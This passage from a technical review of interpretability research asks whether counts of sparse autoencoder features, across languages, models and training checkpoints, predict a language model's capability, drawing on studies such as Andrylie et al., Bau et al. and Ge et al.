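$$\text{Uniqueness} = \frac{\left|\{\,i^*(j) : j = 1,\dots,F\,\}\right|}{F}.$$

A dictionary of 4,096 features with a uniqueness of 0.75 would match only 3,072 planted features. Nobody can calculate this correction for a real language model.

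The researchers trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. At higher L0, features missed fewer of the cases they should fire on but fired wrongly more often, and no setting avoided both errors. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score of the five types, about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the activations. The matching pursuit SAE, which picks its active features one after another, reconstructed the data best but recovered the planted features poorly. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery got worse.

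Few studies vary width, sparsity and the relations between planted features together. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used a design that varies all three and ran 200 SAEs at 10 of its 165 combinations of settings. None of them recovered all the planted features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The typical closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, below the required 0.95. The SAEs also used about ten times as many active features as the data contained, so the sparsity penalty may have been too weak at the settings tested, and the other 155 combinations could give different results.

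### How far these results apply to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat synthetic data as a minimum standard for SAEs. They argue that an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction is very unlikely to work on a language model, where features may be only roughly directions. This seems right, but success on synthetic data may not carry over to real activations. TopK was by far the best method in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests, yet on real activations it had no such advantage over its partly random versions.

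No one can set up the synthetic data to match a particular language model either, because that would require knowing how many features the model has, how they are correlated and how they are arranged in hierarchies. Chanin points out in the audit of SAEBench that planted features have no meaning in words, so a language model has nothing to describe. Synthetic benchmarks therefore can't validate the machine-written labels that many domain counts would rely on.

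Board games have structure, but it differs from that of language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that dictionary features in an Othello model were active far more often than in language models. In some late layers, the average number of features active at once was close to 128, the length of the activation vector. An SAE that relies on each feature being rarely active may behave differently on the Othello model than on a language model.

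More importantly, these experiments hardly vary capability. They compare a trained network with a random one, or use synthetic data that involves no task. A feature count could be near zero in an untrained network and high in a trained one, yet still be useless for distinguishing a strong chess player from a weak one. Board games would be a good place to test this. Researchers could train chess models to different ratings, use the same dictionary settings for each, and see whether coverage of forks, pins and other strategic properties rises with playing strength.

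## Comparing domains within one model

Feature counts for different subjects in one model can all come from a single dictionary, but scores in different subjects are hard to compare. If a model gets 80% on a chemistry exam and 60% on a chess test, the chemistry exam may have been easier. Human languages allow the best comparison, because researchers can translate one set of questions into many languages and measure accuracy in each.

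### Features that belong to one language

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) counted such features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. They used public TopK dictionaries, one for each of the model's 16 layers. Each dictionary has 131,072 features, with 32 active per token, for a total of about two million features across all layers.

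The researchers chose 15 languages. Meta officially supports eight of them (English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai), and the model does reasonably well in another four (Bulgarian, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese). They added Japanese, Korean and Chinese for variety. For each language, they collected 1,000 to 3,000 short texts (roughly 40,000 to 120,000 tokens).

Their rule adapts an earlier method for finding language-specific neurons. For each feature, let $P^k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which it is active. Dividing these rates by their sum gives proportions $P'^k$ that add up to 1, and the entropy

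$$-\sum_{k} P'^k \ln P'^k$$

measures how widely the feature's activity spreads across languages. It is 0 for a feature that fires in only one language and about 2.7 for one that fires equally often in all 15. To be language-specific, a feature also has to pass these thresholds:

- In at least one language, it is active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts.
- In every other language, its activation rate is less than half of its highest rate.

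For example, a feature that fires on 60% of Spanish tokens and 25% of Portuguese tokens would count as Spanish. If it fired on 35% of Portuguese tokens instead, it would belong to both languages and be excluded from the count.

Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features, about one in 3,900, and another 503 shared by two or more languages. Suppressing the language-specific features mostly harmed the model's predictions in the corresponding language, so the model does use them. Most had low entropy, but some exceptions passed the thresholds. One "Turkish" feature fires on 64% of Turkish tokens but has an entropy of 2.1, as high as if its activity were spread evenly over eight languages. It fires most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages such as Italian.

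Machine-written labels would have produced a different count. One Hindi feature fires on about 30% of Hindi tokens, but GPT-4.1 described it as marking references to Pakistan and the year 1947, which appear in the passages where it is most active. When tested with that description, GPT-4.1 recognised only 4% of the passages on which the feature fires.

### The counts beside the accuracy scores

Andrylie and colleagues list the individual features for nine languages, so those counts are exact. They don't give a full list for English, but they describe six English features. They also report that the five main languages of the dictionaries' training text, which include English, each have fewer features than any of the other ten. Korean, one of those ten, has 22, so English must have between 6 and 21.

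The table lists these counts with the model's accuracy on three tests. In XNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets 33%. In PAWS-X it must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in XWinograd which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, so guessing gets 50% on both. A dash means there is no figure.

| Language | Share of dictionaries' training text | Language-specific features | XNLI | PAWS-X | XWinograd |
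|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.0% | 6–21 | 54.5% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| German | 8.3% | 13 | 45.6% | 55.1% | – |
| Spanish | 7.2% | 5 | 43.1% | 56.8% | – |
| French | 6.8% | 11 | 46.2% | 57.0% | 65.1% |
| Italian | 3.7% | 18 | – | – | – |
| Korean | – | 22 | – | 53.9% | – |
| Chinese | – | 24 | 34.0% | 49.9% | 63.9% |
| Russian | – | 26 | 46.6% | – | 59.7% |
| Japanese | – | 33 | – | 53.7% | 60.0% |
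| Vietnamese | – | 37 | 44.0% | – | – |

The remaining five languages (Portuguese, Hindi, Thai, Bulgarian and Turkish) have between 330 and 345 features together, an average of almost 70 each.

Languages with more features do not have higher accuracy. Across the six languages with both an exact feature count and an XNLI score, the rank correlation between the two is 0.14, close to zero. Across the six with a PAWS-X score, it is −0.89, so languages with more features tend to do worse on that test. English has few features but the highest accuracy on all three tests. Hindi, Thai, Bulgarian and Turkish belong to the group with the highest average feature count, but they score between 39% and 43% on XNLI, below English, French, German and Spanish.

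This is only weak evidence that the relationship is negative. Six languages are a very small sample, and the model is so small that many of its scores are close to chance, such as 34% on XNLI and 50% on PAWS-X in Chinese. But the results don't support the idea that the model does better in languages that have more features of their own.

### Why a strong language can have few features

A model that handles a language well may represent it largely with features that also serve other purposes. If the features for the past tense, chemistry and polite requests all fire on English text, the model needs few features that fire only on English. A count that excludes shared features will then be low for English.

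Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found this pattern with a different rule. They took 100 sentences in a language and listed the features that fired on all of them. They then made 100 sequences of random tokens and listed the features that fired on all of those. A feature that fires on meaningless text is probably responding to something general, such as punctuation or spacing, so they removed it:

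$$S_{\text{specific}} = S_{\text{language}} \setminus S_{\text{random}}.$$

In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this removed nearly all the features, usually leaving fewer than five per language. Andrylie and colleagues similarly found an average of about two per language in each layer. Of the five languages that Wong and colleagues examined closely (English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese), English consistently had the fewest features. Even its top-ranked feature was barely active on English text, whereas the top features for the other languages were strongly active on text in those languages.

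Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts because models like Llama learn mostly from English. Consistent with this, the features that did not belong to any one language were notably more active on English than on the other four. But the filter may also contribute. They drew random tokens uniformly from the model's vocabulary, which contains many English words and parts of words, so the filter may have removed some genuine features of English.

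Andrylie and colleagues also suggest that their result may arise because English features are too narrow to pass the threshold. Nearly three quarters of the dictionaries' training text was English, which favored dividing English finely. A broad feature that fires on 40% of a language's tokens passes the 10% threshold. If a dictionary replaces it with five narrower features that each fire on 8% of tokens, none of them passes, so splitting lowers the count instead of raising it as it usually does.

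This could also explain why Vietnamese has 37 features even though it is not among the main languages in the dictionaries' training text. A dictionary trained on little text in a language may reconstruct most of that language's tokens from a few broad features, and those are the features that pass.

A language's feature count also depends on which other languages it is compared with. Spanish has three close relatives among the 15 languages (French, Italian and Portuguese), while Vietnamese has none. Andrylie and colleagues found that the four Romance languages share many features. If they had left out the other three, some of these shared features would have counted as Spanish, raising its total without any change to the model.

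The texts also differed between languages. Andrylie and colleagues combined three collections, not all of which cover every language. English, German, French, Spanish and Chinese appear in all three, so their features had to fire on 98% of a more varied set of texts. Text length also affects whether a feature reaches 98%. A feature that fires on a random 10% of tokens would appear in about 98.5% of texts 40 tokens long, but in only 88% of texts 20 tokens long.

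These feature counts could be a misleading measure of skill, as a test of language identification shows. Andrylie and colleagues built a classifier that adds up how often each language's features fire in a passage and picks the language with the highest total. They tried it with two of Google's Gemma 2 models, in which English has the fewest features of all 15 languages. The classifier recognised about 10% of English passages with the 2-billion-parameter model and none with the 9-billion-parameter one, while fastText, an ordinary language classifier, recognised all of them. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the failure to a bias towards languages with more features. Google trained both models mostly on English, so ranking languages by feature count would put English last even though it is probably the models' best language.

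### Weaker activations in weaker languages

A study that measured how strongly features fire, instead of how many there are, found a pattern in the expected direction. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, used public dictionaries with 16,384 features for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. They started with English phrases that strongly activated a feature and had translation software put them into nine other languages. They then compared the average activation of the same features in two groups of languages:

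$$\Delta_l = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{high}} - \bar{A}_{\text{low}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{high}}} \times 100.$$

Here $l$ is the layer. The "high" group contains languages with plenty of training text (English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian), and the "low" group contains those with less (Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi).

Activations were weaker in the second group in every layer. The gap peaked at 26% in layer 6 and was about 20% in the last layer. Languages whose activations were further below English's also had lower accuracy. The correlation was −0.95 on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), −0.93 on HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and −0.95 on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). On ARC-Challenge, the model got 54% in English, 45% in Spanish and 26% in Marathi, where guessing would get about 25%.

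These correlations are much stronger than anything in the feature counts, but the way Sin and colleagues chose the phrases could have produced much of the gap. They used only English phrases that activated a feature to at least 80% of its recorded maximum, so almost any change to a phrase would tend to reduce the activation, including translation into a language the model knows well. They also translated fragments of about seven tokens, which give translation software little context. They acknowledge that translation errors may be worse for the languages with less data. If so, the errors would weaken activations in the same languages where the model has low accuracy.

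The gap also says nothing about the number of features, because Sin and colleagues compared the same features in every language. The average activation of a feature over a set of phrases is

$$\bar{A} = d\,\bar{a},$$

where $d$ is the share of phrases on which it fires and $\bar{a}$ is its average strength when it does. A 25% gap could mean that features fire on three quarters as many phrases or that they fire on just as many at three quarters of the strength.

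These results are consistent with the low counts for English. If the model handles English mainly with general features, English text will activate those features strongly, and few features will be specific to English.

Sin and colleagues then tested whether stronger activations would improve performance. They trained the model further so that its activations for other languages moved closer to those for English. Malayalam activations in layer 20 rose by 88%, but the effect on accuracy was mixed:

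| Test, in Malayalam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| MMLU | 29.1% | 25.1% |
| HellaSwag | 29.4% | 27.0% |

The small gain on ARC-Challenge could be due to chance, since the test had about 2,500 questions. The losses are less likely to be, because those tests were larger. So raising the activations was not enough to improve the model's Malayalam, whatever explains the correlation across languages.

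### Having a feature and using it

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* that an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B solved 57% of a set of mathematics problems in English but only 48% of the same problems in Thai. The number of features available for mathematics cannot explain this difference, because the model and dictionary are the same in both cases. The prompt's language can only change which features become active and how strongly.

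Song and colleagues tested whether the model was failing to use features it had. They looked for problems that it solved in English but not in the other language, and picked out features that were prominent in the correct English solutions but not in the failed ones. They then added those features' directions to the activations while the model worked in the weaker language. Accuracy rose from 48.2% to 49.2% in Thai, from 49.2% to 52.4% in Korean and from 48.2% to 51.8% in Vietnamese. Across two mathematics benchmarks, with either English or Spanish as the stronger language, adding the directions closed 25–33% of the average gap between the stronger and weaker languages.

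This suggests that part of the gap comes from weak activation of features that the model already has. The evidence is not conclusive, because the features were selected using the model's right and wrong answers on the same benchmarks. A random set of features also did slightly better than the selected ones in Vietnamese (52.3%), although it lowered accuracy in Thai and Korean. If the explanation is right, even a perfect count of the features for mathematics would miss this part of the gap.

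### Attaching benchmark scores to features

Instead of treating features as evidence of skill, researchers can measure skill with a benchmark and use features to sort the questions. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, do this with a method called Competency Gaps. For each question $i$ in benchmark $b$, let $m_b(i)$ be the model's score, from 0 to 1, and let $\tilde{s}_{c,i}$ be the average activity of feature $c$ per token of the question. The feature's score on that benchmark is

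$$\chi^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_i m_b(i)\,\tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\sum_i \tilde{s}_{c,i}}.$$

This is the model's average score, weighted by how active the feature is on each question. Suppose a feature has an activity of 2 on a question the model gets right, 6 on one it gets wrong, and 0 on all the others. Its score is $2/(2+6) = 0.25$. Bohacek and colleagues average a feature's scores over all the benchmarks in which it is active to get its overall score.

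Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with ten benchmarks covering factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. The highest-scoring features included one for stepping through sequences in computer programs and one for an assistant promising to do its best. The lowest-scoring included features for the addition sign, politely rejecting inappropriate requests, formatting historical dates and checking for palindromes. The scores were stable when the researchers dropped a random fifth of the questions and repeated this 100 times, with a standard deviation of 0.014.

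They warn that activating a concept does not imply competence in it. In their method, all the information about skill comes from the benchmark scores, and the activations only determine how to divide those scores among features. The method does not use the number of features. If a wider dictionary replaced the palindrome feature with five features that fired on the same questions at a fifth of the strength, each of the five would have the same score as the original.

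One of their robustness checks also suggests that the results depend more on the questions than on the dictionary. They repeated the analysis of Llama's answers using Gemma-2-2B's activations and dictionary. Although Llama's dictionary has 2.8 times as many features, the overall score distributions and the broad themes among the best and worst features were similar. The features therefore seem to work largely as topic labels for the questions, and another model's features work nearly as well.

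A low score doesn't necessarily reveal a weakness in that topic, because some features may fire mainly on hard questions. For example, suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, whatever the topic. A feature with 80% of its activity on hard questions would score

$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42,$$

while one with 20% of its activity on hard questions would score 0.78. The model is equally good at both topics, but the first looks like a serious gap. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave the correction for question difficulty to future work. It could affect the addition sign, for instance, if that feature fires most on long calculations.

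The method also can't score a concept that has no feature, and about 40% of London's boroughs had none in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature that fires on a benchmark's questions may also have little to do with the benchmark. When Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge which features were relevant, it chose between 5% and 35% of Llama's dictionary, depending on the benchmark. In Gemma's dictionary, it chose 53% for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and 8% for WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. Those percentages are a kind of domain feature count, but they probably reflect how many subjects the questions cover. Once there is a way to correct for difficulty, a researcher could still use the method to test whether feature counts track skill, by grouping features by subject and comparing each group's size with its average score.

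### Data frequency as a common cause

Even if subjects with more features did have higher scores, both could result from how often a subject appears in the training text. More text about a subject usually makes a model better at it and, by the frequency rule, gives a dictionary more features for it. The model and the dictionary tend to be trained on similar text, so a subject that is common in one training set is usually common in the other.

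Languages can differ greatly in how often they appear in training data. Song and colleagues report that English makes up 86.2% of FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training language models. Vietnamese, Korean, Thai and Swahili together make up less than 4%.

Suppose chemistry appears ten times as often as mineralogy in the training text of both the model and its dictionary. The model will probably be better at chemistry because it was trained on more of it. The dictionary will also have about ten times as many features for chemistry as for mineralogy, if the concepts in both subjects follow Zipf's law and the dictionary covers neither subject completely. If a researcher then trains a new dictionary on text in which the two subjects are equally common, it will have roughly the same number of features for each, but the model will still be better at chemistry.

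In the language studies, frequency may have had the opposite effect on the count. More English text makes a model better at English, but it may also lead the model to use the same features for English and for general concepts, and the dictionary to split English into narrower features. Both reduce the number of features that count as broad and exclusive to English. Frequency can therefore make feature count and capability correlate positively under one counting rule and negatively under another.

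Researchers could separate these effects by training a dictionary on equal amounts of text in each language, as Andrylie and colleagues suggest. This would even out the dictionary's training text without changing the model's skills. If the counts still tracked accuracy, researchers could then compare languages that were equally common in the model's own training text, to see whether the count predicts accuracy when frequency is held constant. This would be difficult with only 15 languages, because the common ones also tend to be European, use the Latin alphabet and have close relatives in the set. Academic subjects would provide a larger sample, but researchers would first have to make the exams equally difficult across subjects.

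## Comparing models and stages of training

Comparing models on one subject avoids the problem of matching exams across subjects, because every model can take the same chemistry exam. But the feature counts become harder to compare, because each model usually has its own dictionary. Before they had SAEs, vision researchers studied a simpler version of the question by counting a network's own units, so they didn't have to choose a dictionary.

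### Concept detectors in vision networks

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted how many visual concepts had a matching unit in an image network. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing each of more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps, wheels and colours. For each unit $k$, they took the regions $M_k$ where its activity was in the top 0.5% of its range, and measured their overlap with the regions $L_c$ marked for concept $c$:

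$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04. Several units can detect the same concept, so the researchers counted distinct concepts. Other thresholds changed the counts but not how the networks ranked.

Bau and colleagues then tested whether networks with more detectors were more useful for a new task by training a simple classifier on each network's last convolutional layer to recognise human actions in photographs. Accuracy was generally higher for networks with more distinct object detectors, which supports the idea that feature counts predict capability. However, the networks formed two clusters, one for those trained with human labels and one for those trained without, so part of the correlation may reflect that difference. The most accurate network, a ResNet-152 trained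 to classify objects, had fewer object detectors than a ResNet-152 trained to classify scenes. Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on which concepts a network detects as well as how many.

They also showed that a count can fall sharply without any loss of ability. They took a layer of 256 units and applied a random rotation $Q$, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. This removed 80% of the distinct detectors. But if the rest of the network computes $g(x)$ from the original layer, then

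$$g'(r) = g(Q^{\top} r)$$

gives exactly the same answers from the rotated layer $r = Qx$. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that rotation also substantially reduced the number of detectors in networks trained on two other image collections.

This problem doesn't carry over to SAEs. An SAE can learn directions at any angle, so if the activations rotate, its features can rotate with them and fire on the same inputs as before. But Bau and colleagues found similar mismatches when they changed how they trained the networks. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, left accuracy almost the same (50.5%, compared with 50.0%) but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer, along with some changes to the layers after it, produced many more distinct detectors,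 while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, from 768 units to 1,024 or 2,048, added few new concepts. The network may have reached its capacity, or it may have had detectors for all the concepts that helped with its task.

### Generalisation and scale

A model can get a high score by memorising its training examples, and features may help to reveal this. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. They varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and trained two networks for each number. All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels.

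The researchers extracted eight features from each network, using a method that predates SAEs. Two of the researchers then judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and influenced the network's estimate of success in a sensible way. The table averages the results over both networks, and the interpretability results over both judges as well.

| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
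|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Interpretable features were more common in networks that did well on new CoinRun levels. Hilton and colleagues explain this with a *diversity hypothesis*, which proposes that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training data are varied enough. The arrangement of objects varied between levels, and the features the researchers could interpret were mostly for objects.

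The relationship wasn't steady. Success on new levels rose by 11 points between 100 and 1,000 training levels, without any increase in interpretable features. The judgments of interpretability were also subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other rated 9%. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They looked at eight features in every network, so their result concerns the share of features that are interpretable, not the total number.

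Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found no such relationship across nine image classifiers. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were about 60% to 85% accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. For each model, they chose about 84 units at random. More than 1,900 online workers saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more.

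When the examples were real photographs, the workers chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, the workers tended to do worse on the more accurate models. The newest model designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

Despite these results, better models could still have more interpretable units in total. If 80% of units are interpretable in both a small network and a large one, the large one has more interpretable units.

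### Dictionaries for larger language models

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries for OpenAI models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 features active per token, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Error also fell more slowly with dictionary width for larger models.

One explanation is that larger models represent more properties. But larger models also usually have longer activation vectors and may have more properties active at once, so 32 active features may be too few for them. Gao and colleagues also point out that activations may contain unstructured noise, which is much harder for an SAE to reconstruct. They measured total error rather than error on any one subject, so the result does not show what the additional features would represent.

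It also doesn't give a fixed ratio between the models' feature counts. Suppose that error falls with width $F$ as $F^{-\beta}$, so that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes

$$F = \varepsilon^{-1/\beta}$$

features. Let $\beta$ be 0.10 for a small model and 0.09 for a large one. To bring the error down to one half, the large model needs 2.2 times as many features. To bring it down to one quarter, it needs 4.7 times as many. The apparent difference in the number of features therefore depends on how accurate a reconstruction the researcher wants.

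Comparing published dictionaries is even harder, because different people may have trained them with different settings. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B, a model about 70 times larger, on the same 688 short texts. About 1% of the features in GPT-2's dictionaries were active on a given text, compared with 7–38% of those in Gemma's.

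The dictionaries could produce much of this gap, so it does not by itself show that Gemma has a richer representation of each text. The number of features active on a text depends on how many are active per token, which the dictionary's trainer controls. If features fire independently on each token, a text of 30 tokens would activate about 3% of a dictionary whose features all have a density of 0.001, and 14% if the density were 0.005. Two dictionaries of the same width could differ this much on the same model if one had 20 features active per token and the other had 100. They could also differ in random seed and architecture, which Hoang and colleagues warn makes raw counts hard to compare.

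The order of the texts is more informative than the totals. The post ranks kinds of text, such as mathematics written in symbols or in words, by how many features they activated. The rankings for Gemma and GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.87, even though Gemma answered every problem in a basic mathematics test correctly and GPT-2 answered none. If the number of active features reflected skill, mathematical texts should rank much higher for Gemma than for GPT-2. The similar rankings suggest that the number depends mainly on the text.

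### Following one model through training

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training, is cleaner than comparing different models. Researchers often use the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from random weights (step 0) to the end of training (step 143,000).

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues come closest to matched counts in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026). They trained a separate TopK dictionary for each of four layers of Pythia-160M at seven checkpoints, always with the same settings. They counted a feature as active if it fired on at least 0.5% of 20,000 tokens.

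| Training step | Active features, four layers | Active features without the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,327 | 2,657 |
| 1,000 | 3,198 | 2,440 |
| 10,000 | 3,606 | 2,768 |
| 40,000 | 3,054 | 2,476 |
| 80,000 | 3,115 | 2,503 |
| 120,000 | 2,295 | 2,256 |
| 143,000 | 2,408 | 2,371 |

The untrained model had more active features than the finished one, even though training reduced its loss, which was still above 5 at step 1,000, to about 2.9. Much of the late drop in features came from the last layer, where the number fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000 while the model's overall loss kept falling. Training the last layer's final dictionary on ten times as much data gave 38 active features instead of 37, so an undertrained dictionary does not explain the drop. Even without that layer, the finished model had 11% fewer active features than the untrained model.

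The 0.5% rule limits what this result shows about a subject such as chemistry. Few chemical concepts come up once in every 200 tokens, so the count leaves out most of the specialised features that a domain count would include. With 32 features active per token, the rule also caps the count at $32/0.005 = 6{,}400$ features per layer, however wide the dictionary is. The main dictionaries were trained on at most about 256,000 tokens, compared with 5 million in Ghosh and colleagues' shortest runs.

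Pythia-410M finished with 4,114 active features in four layers, compared with 2,408 for Pythia-160M. This is consistent with better models having more features, but the larger model's dictionaries were also a third wider, and the smaller model's total includes the collapsed layer.

Stecher and colleagues also matched features between checkpoints by comparing which tokens they fired on. In Pythia-160M, 51 features persisted through most of training, and removing them together raised the loss by 0.90. Nearly all of that effect came from 19 features with unclear labels, many of which fired on fragments of characters or encoding errors. Removing the 32 with clearer labels together had almost no effect. Counting only clearly labeled features would therefore include those 32 and miss the 19 that the model seemed to rely on most.

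### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Using the finished model's dictionary for every checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE trained on the final version of Pythia-160M's unembedding (the matrix that turns the final activations into scores for each possible next token) failed on early checkpoints. Separate SAEs could reconstruct each checkpoint, but they needed many more active features, and feature 500 in one was unrelated to feature 500 in another.

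A *crosscoder* is a dictionary that several models or checkpoints share. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained one on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. For a token $x$ with activations $a^\theta(x)$ at checkpoint $\theta$, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature activities from all the checkpoints and then reconstructs each one:

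$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{enc}\,a^\theta(x) + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{dec}\, f(x) + b^\theta_{dec}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak activities to zero. Each feature has a decoder direction at each checkpoint, and the sparsity penalty shortens it at checkpoints where the feature isn't useful. Its length, $\lVert W^\theta_{dec,i}\rVert$, therefore indicates how strongly feature $i$ is present at checkpoint $\theta$. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect when each feature was active. The classifiers' error correlated with this length at −0.87 on average, so features with longer directions were easier to detect.

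Some features were present from the start and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after the fastest fall in the model's loss. Before then, the model had mainly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and its loss had nearly reached the lowest value those statistics allow. In the quantization model, loss falls as a network acquires quanta. If quanta were dictionary features, loss should have fallen fastest while features were forming fastest, but it did so earlier.

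As training continued, the kinds of features changed in a way that fits growing ability. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and those that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, those that peaked later tended to be more complex (correlation 0.31). *Sparse Features Through Time*, a forum post, reports a similar order for Pythia-70M, using features matched between separate SAEs.

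Ge and colleagues also looked for the features behind specific skills, such as subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk"). They ranked all 98,304 features in a crosscoder for Pythia-160M by their estimated effect. Removing a few tens of the top features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. The features that contributed most to agreement changed during training. The model could therefore improve by replacing a feature with a more accurate one, without changing the number of features.

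### Features that change after accuracy levels off

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found that features can keep changing while performance stays the same. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on sets of two or three checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion. It then stayed about the same until training ended at 286 billion.

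For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would hurt the model's preference for the correct verb. They call this its indirect effect, IE. They then compared its effect at checkpoint $c$ with its total effect across the checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}^{c}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}^{c}_i|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}^{c'}_i|}.$$

A score of 1 means the feature matters only at that checkpoint. One feature for compound nouns scored 1.00 at 4 billion tokens and 0.00 at 286 billion, while a feature for prepositions scored 0.01 and 0.99. The two checkpoints shared many important features, but others mattered at only one of them. Checkpoints can therefore reach the same accuracy using different features.

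As BLOOM, a multilingual model, was trained, features shared by several languages replaced some that were specific to one. After 6 billion tokens, it had a feature that fired only on English main verbs. A feature that was important at both 6 and 55 billion tokens fired on words for "boss" in five languages, including "jefe" and "chefe". The ten most important features for different languages overlapped more after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, especially for languages written in the Latin alphabet, although the model's accuracy was similar at both points.

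Merging features in this way would lower the number of language-specific features without any loss of skill. For example, if a model replaces separate English, French and Spanish features for relative pronouns with one shared feature, it has three fewer language-specific features. This could help explain why Andrylie and colleagues found so few language-specific features for some of their model's strongest languages. However, Bayazit and colleagues always compared the ten most important features, so they measured how many were shared rather than how many each language had.

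### The effective number of features

A count gives a feature that fires constantly the same weight as one that hardly ever fires. An *effective number* gives more weight to features that account for more of the activity. If feature $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total, the usual formula is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

For 100 equally active features, this gives 100. If one of them accounts for 90% of the activity and the other 99 share the rest equally, it gives about 2.2.

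*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the entropy of SAE activations to estimate how many neurons a network would need to represent its features without interference. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, raised this number when the task was simple relative to the network's capacity and lowered it when the task was demanding. Training for the same ability can therefore raise or lower the estimate.

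Stecher and colleagues report a related measure, *effective rank*, which applies the same formula to the variance along each independent direction in a layer. It doesn't require an SAE, so it doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary. Effective rank was lower at the end of training than at step 10,000 in all eight Pythia layers they examined, and in layer 11 of Pythia-410M it fell from 160 to 6. That layer could still have represented more than six things, because a few directions with very large values can account for most of the variance while many others still carry information.

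Ge and colleagues measured how much of the activation space the features occupied. Following Elhage and colleagues, they gave each feature a *dimensionality*:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is its decoder direction and $\hat W_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature that overlaps with no other has a dimensionality of 1. Two equally strong features that point in opposite directions have one half each, because they share a single dimension. The total fell early in training and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M.

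The total was a smaller share of the available dimensions in Pythia-6.9B than in the much smaller model. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's crosscoder having fewer features (32,768, compared with 98,304 for the small model). The measure therefore still depends on dictionary size.

### Shared dictionaries for different models

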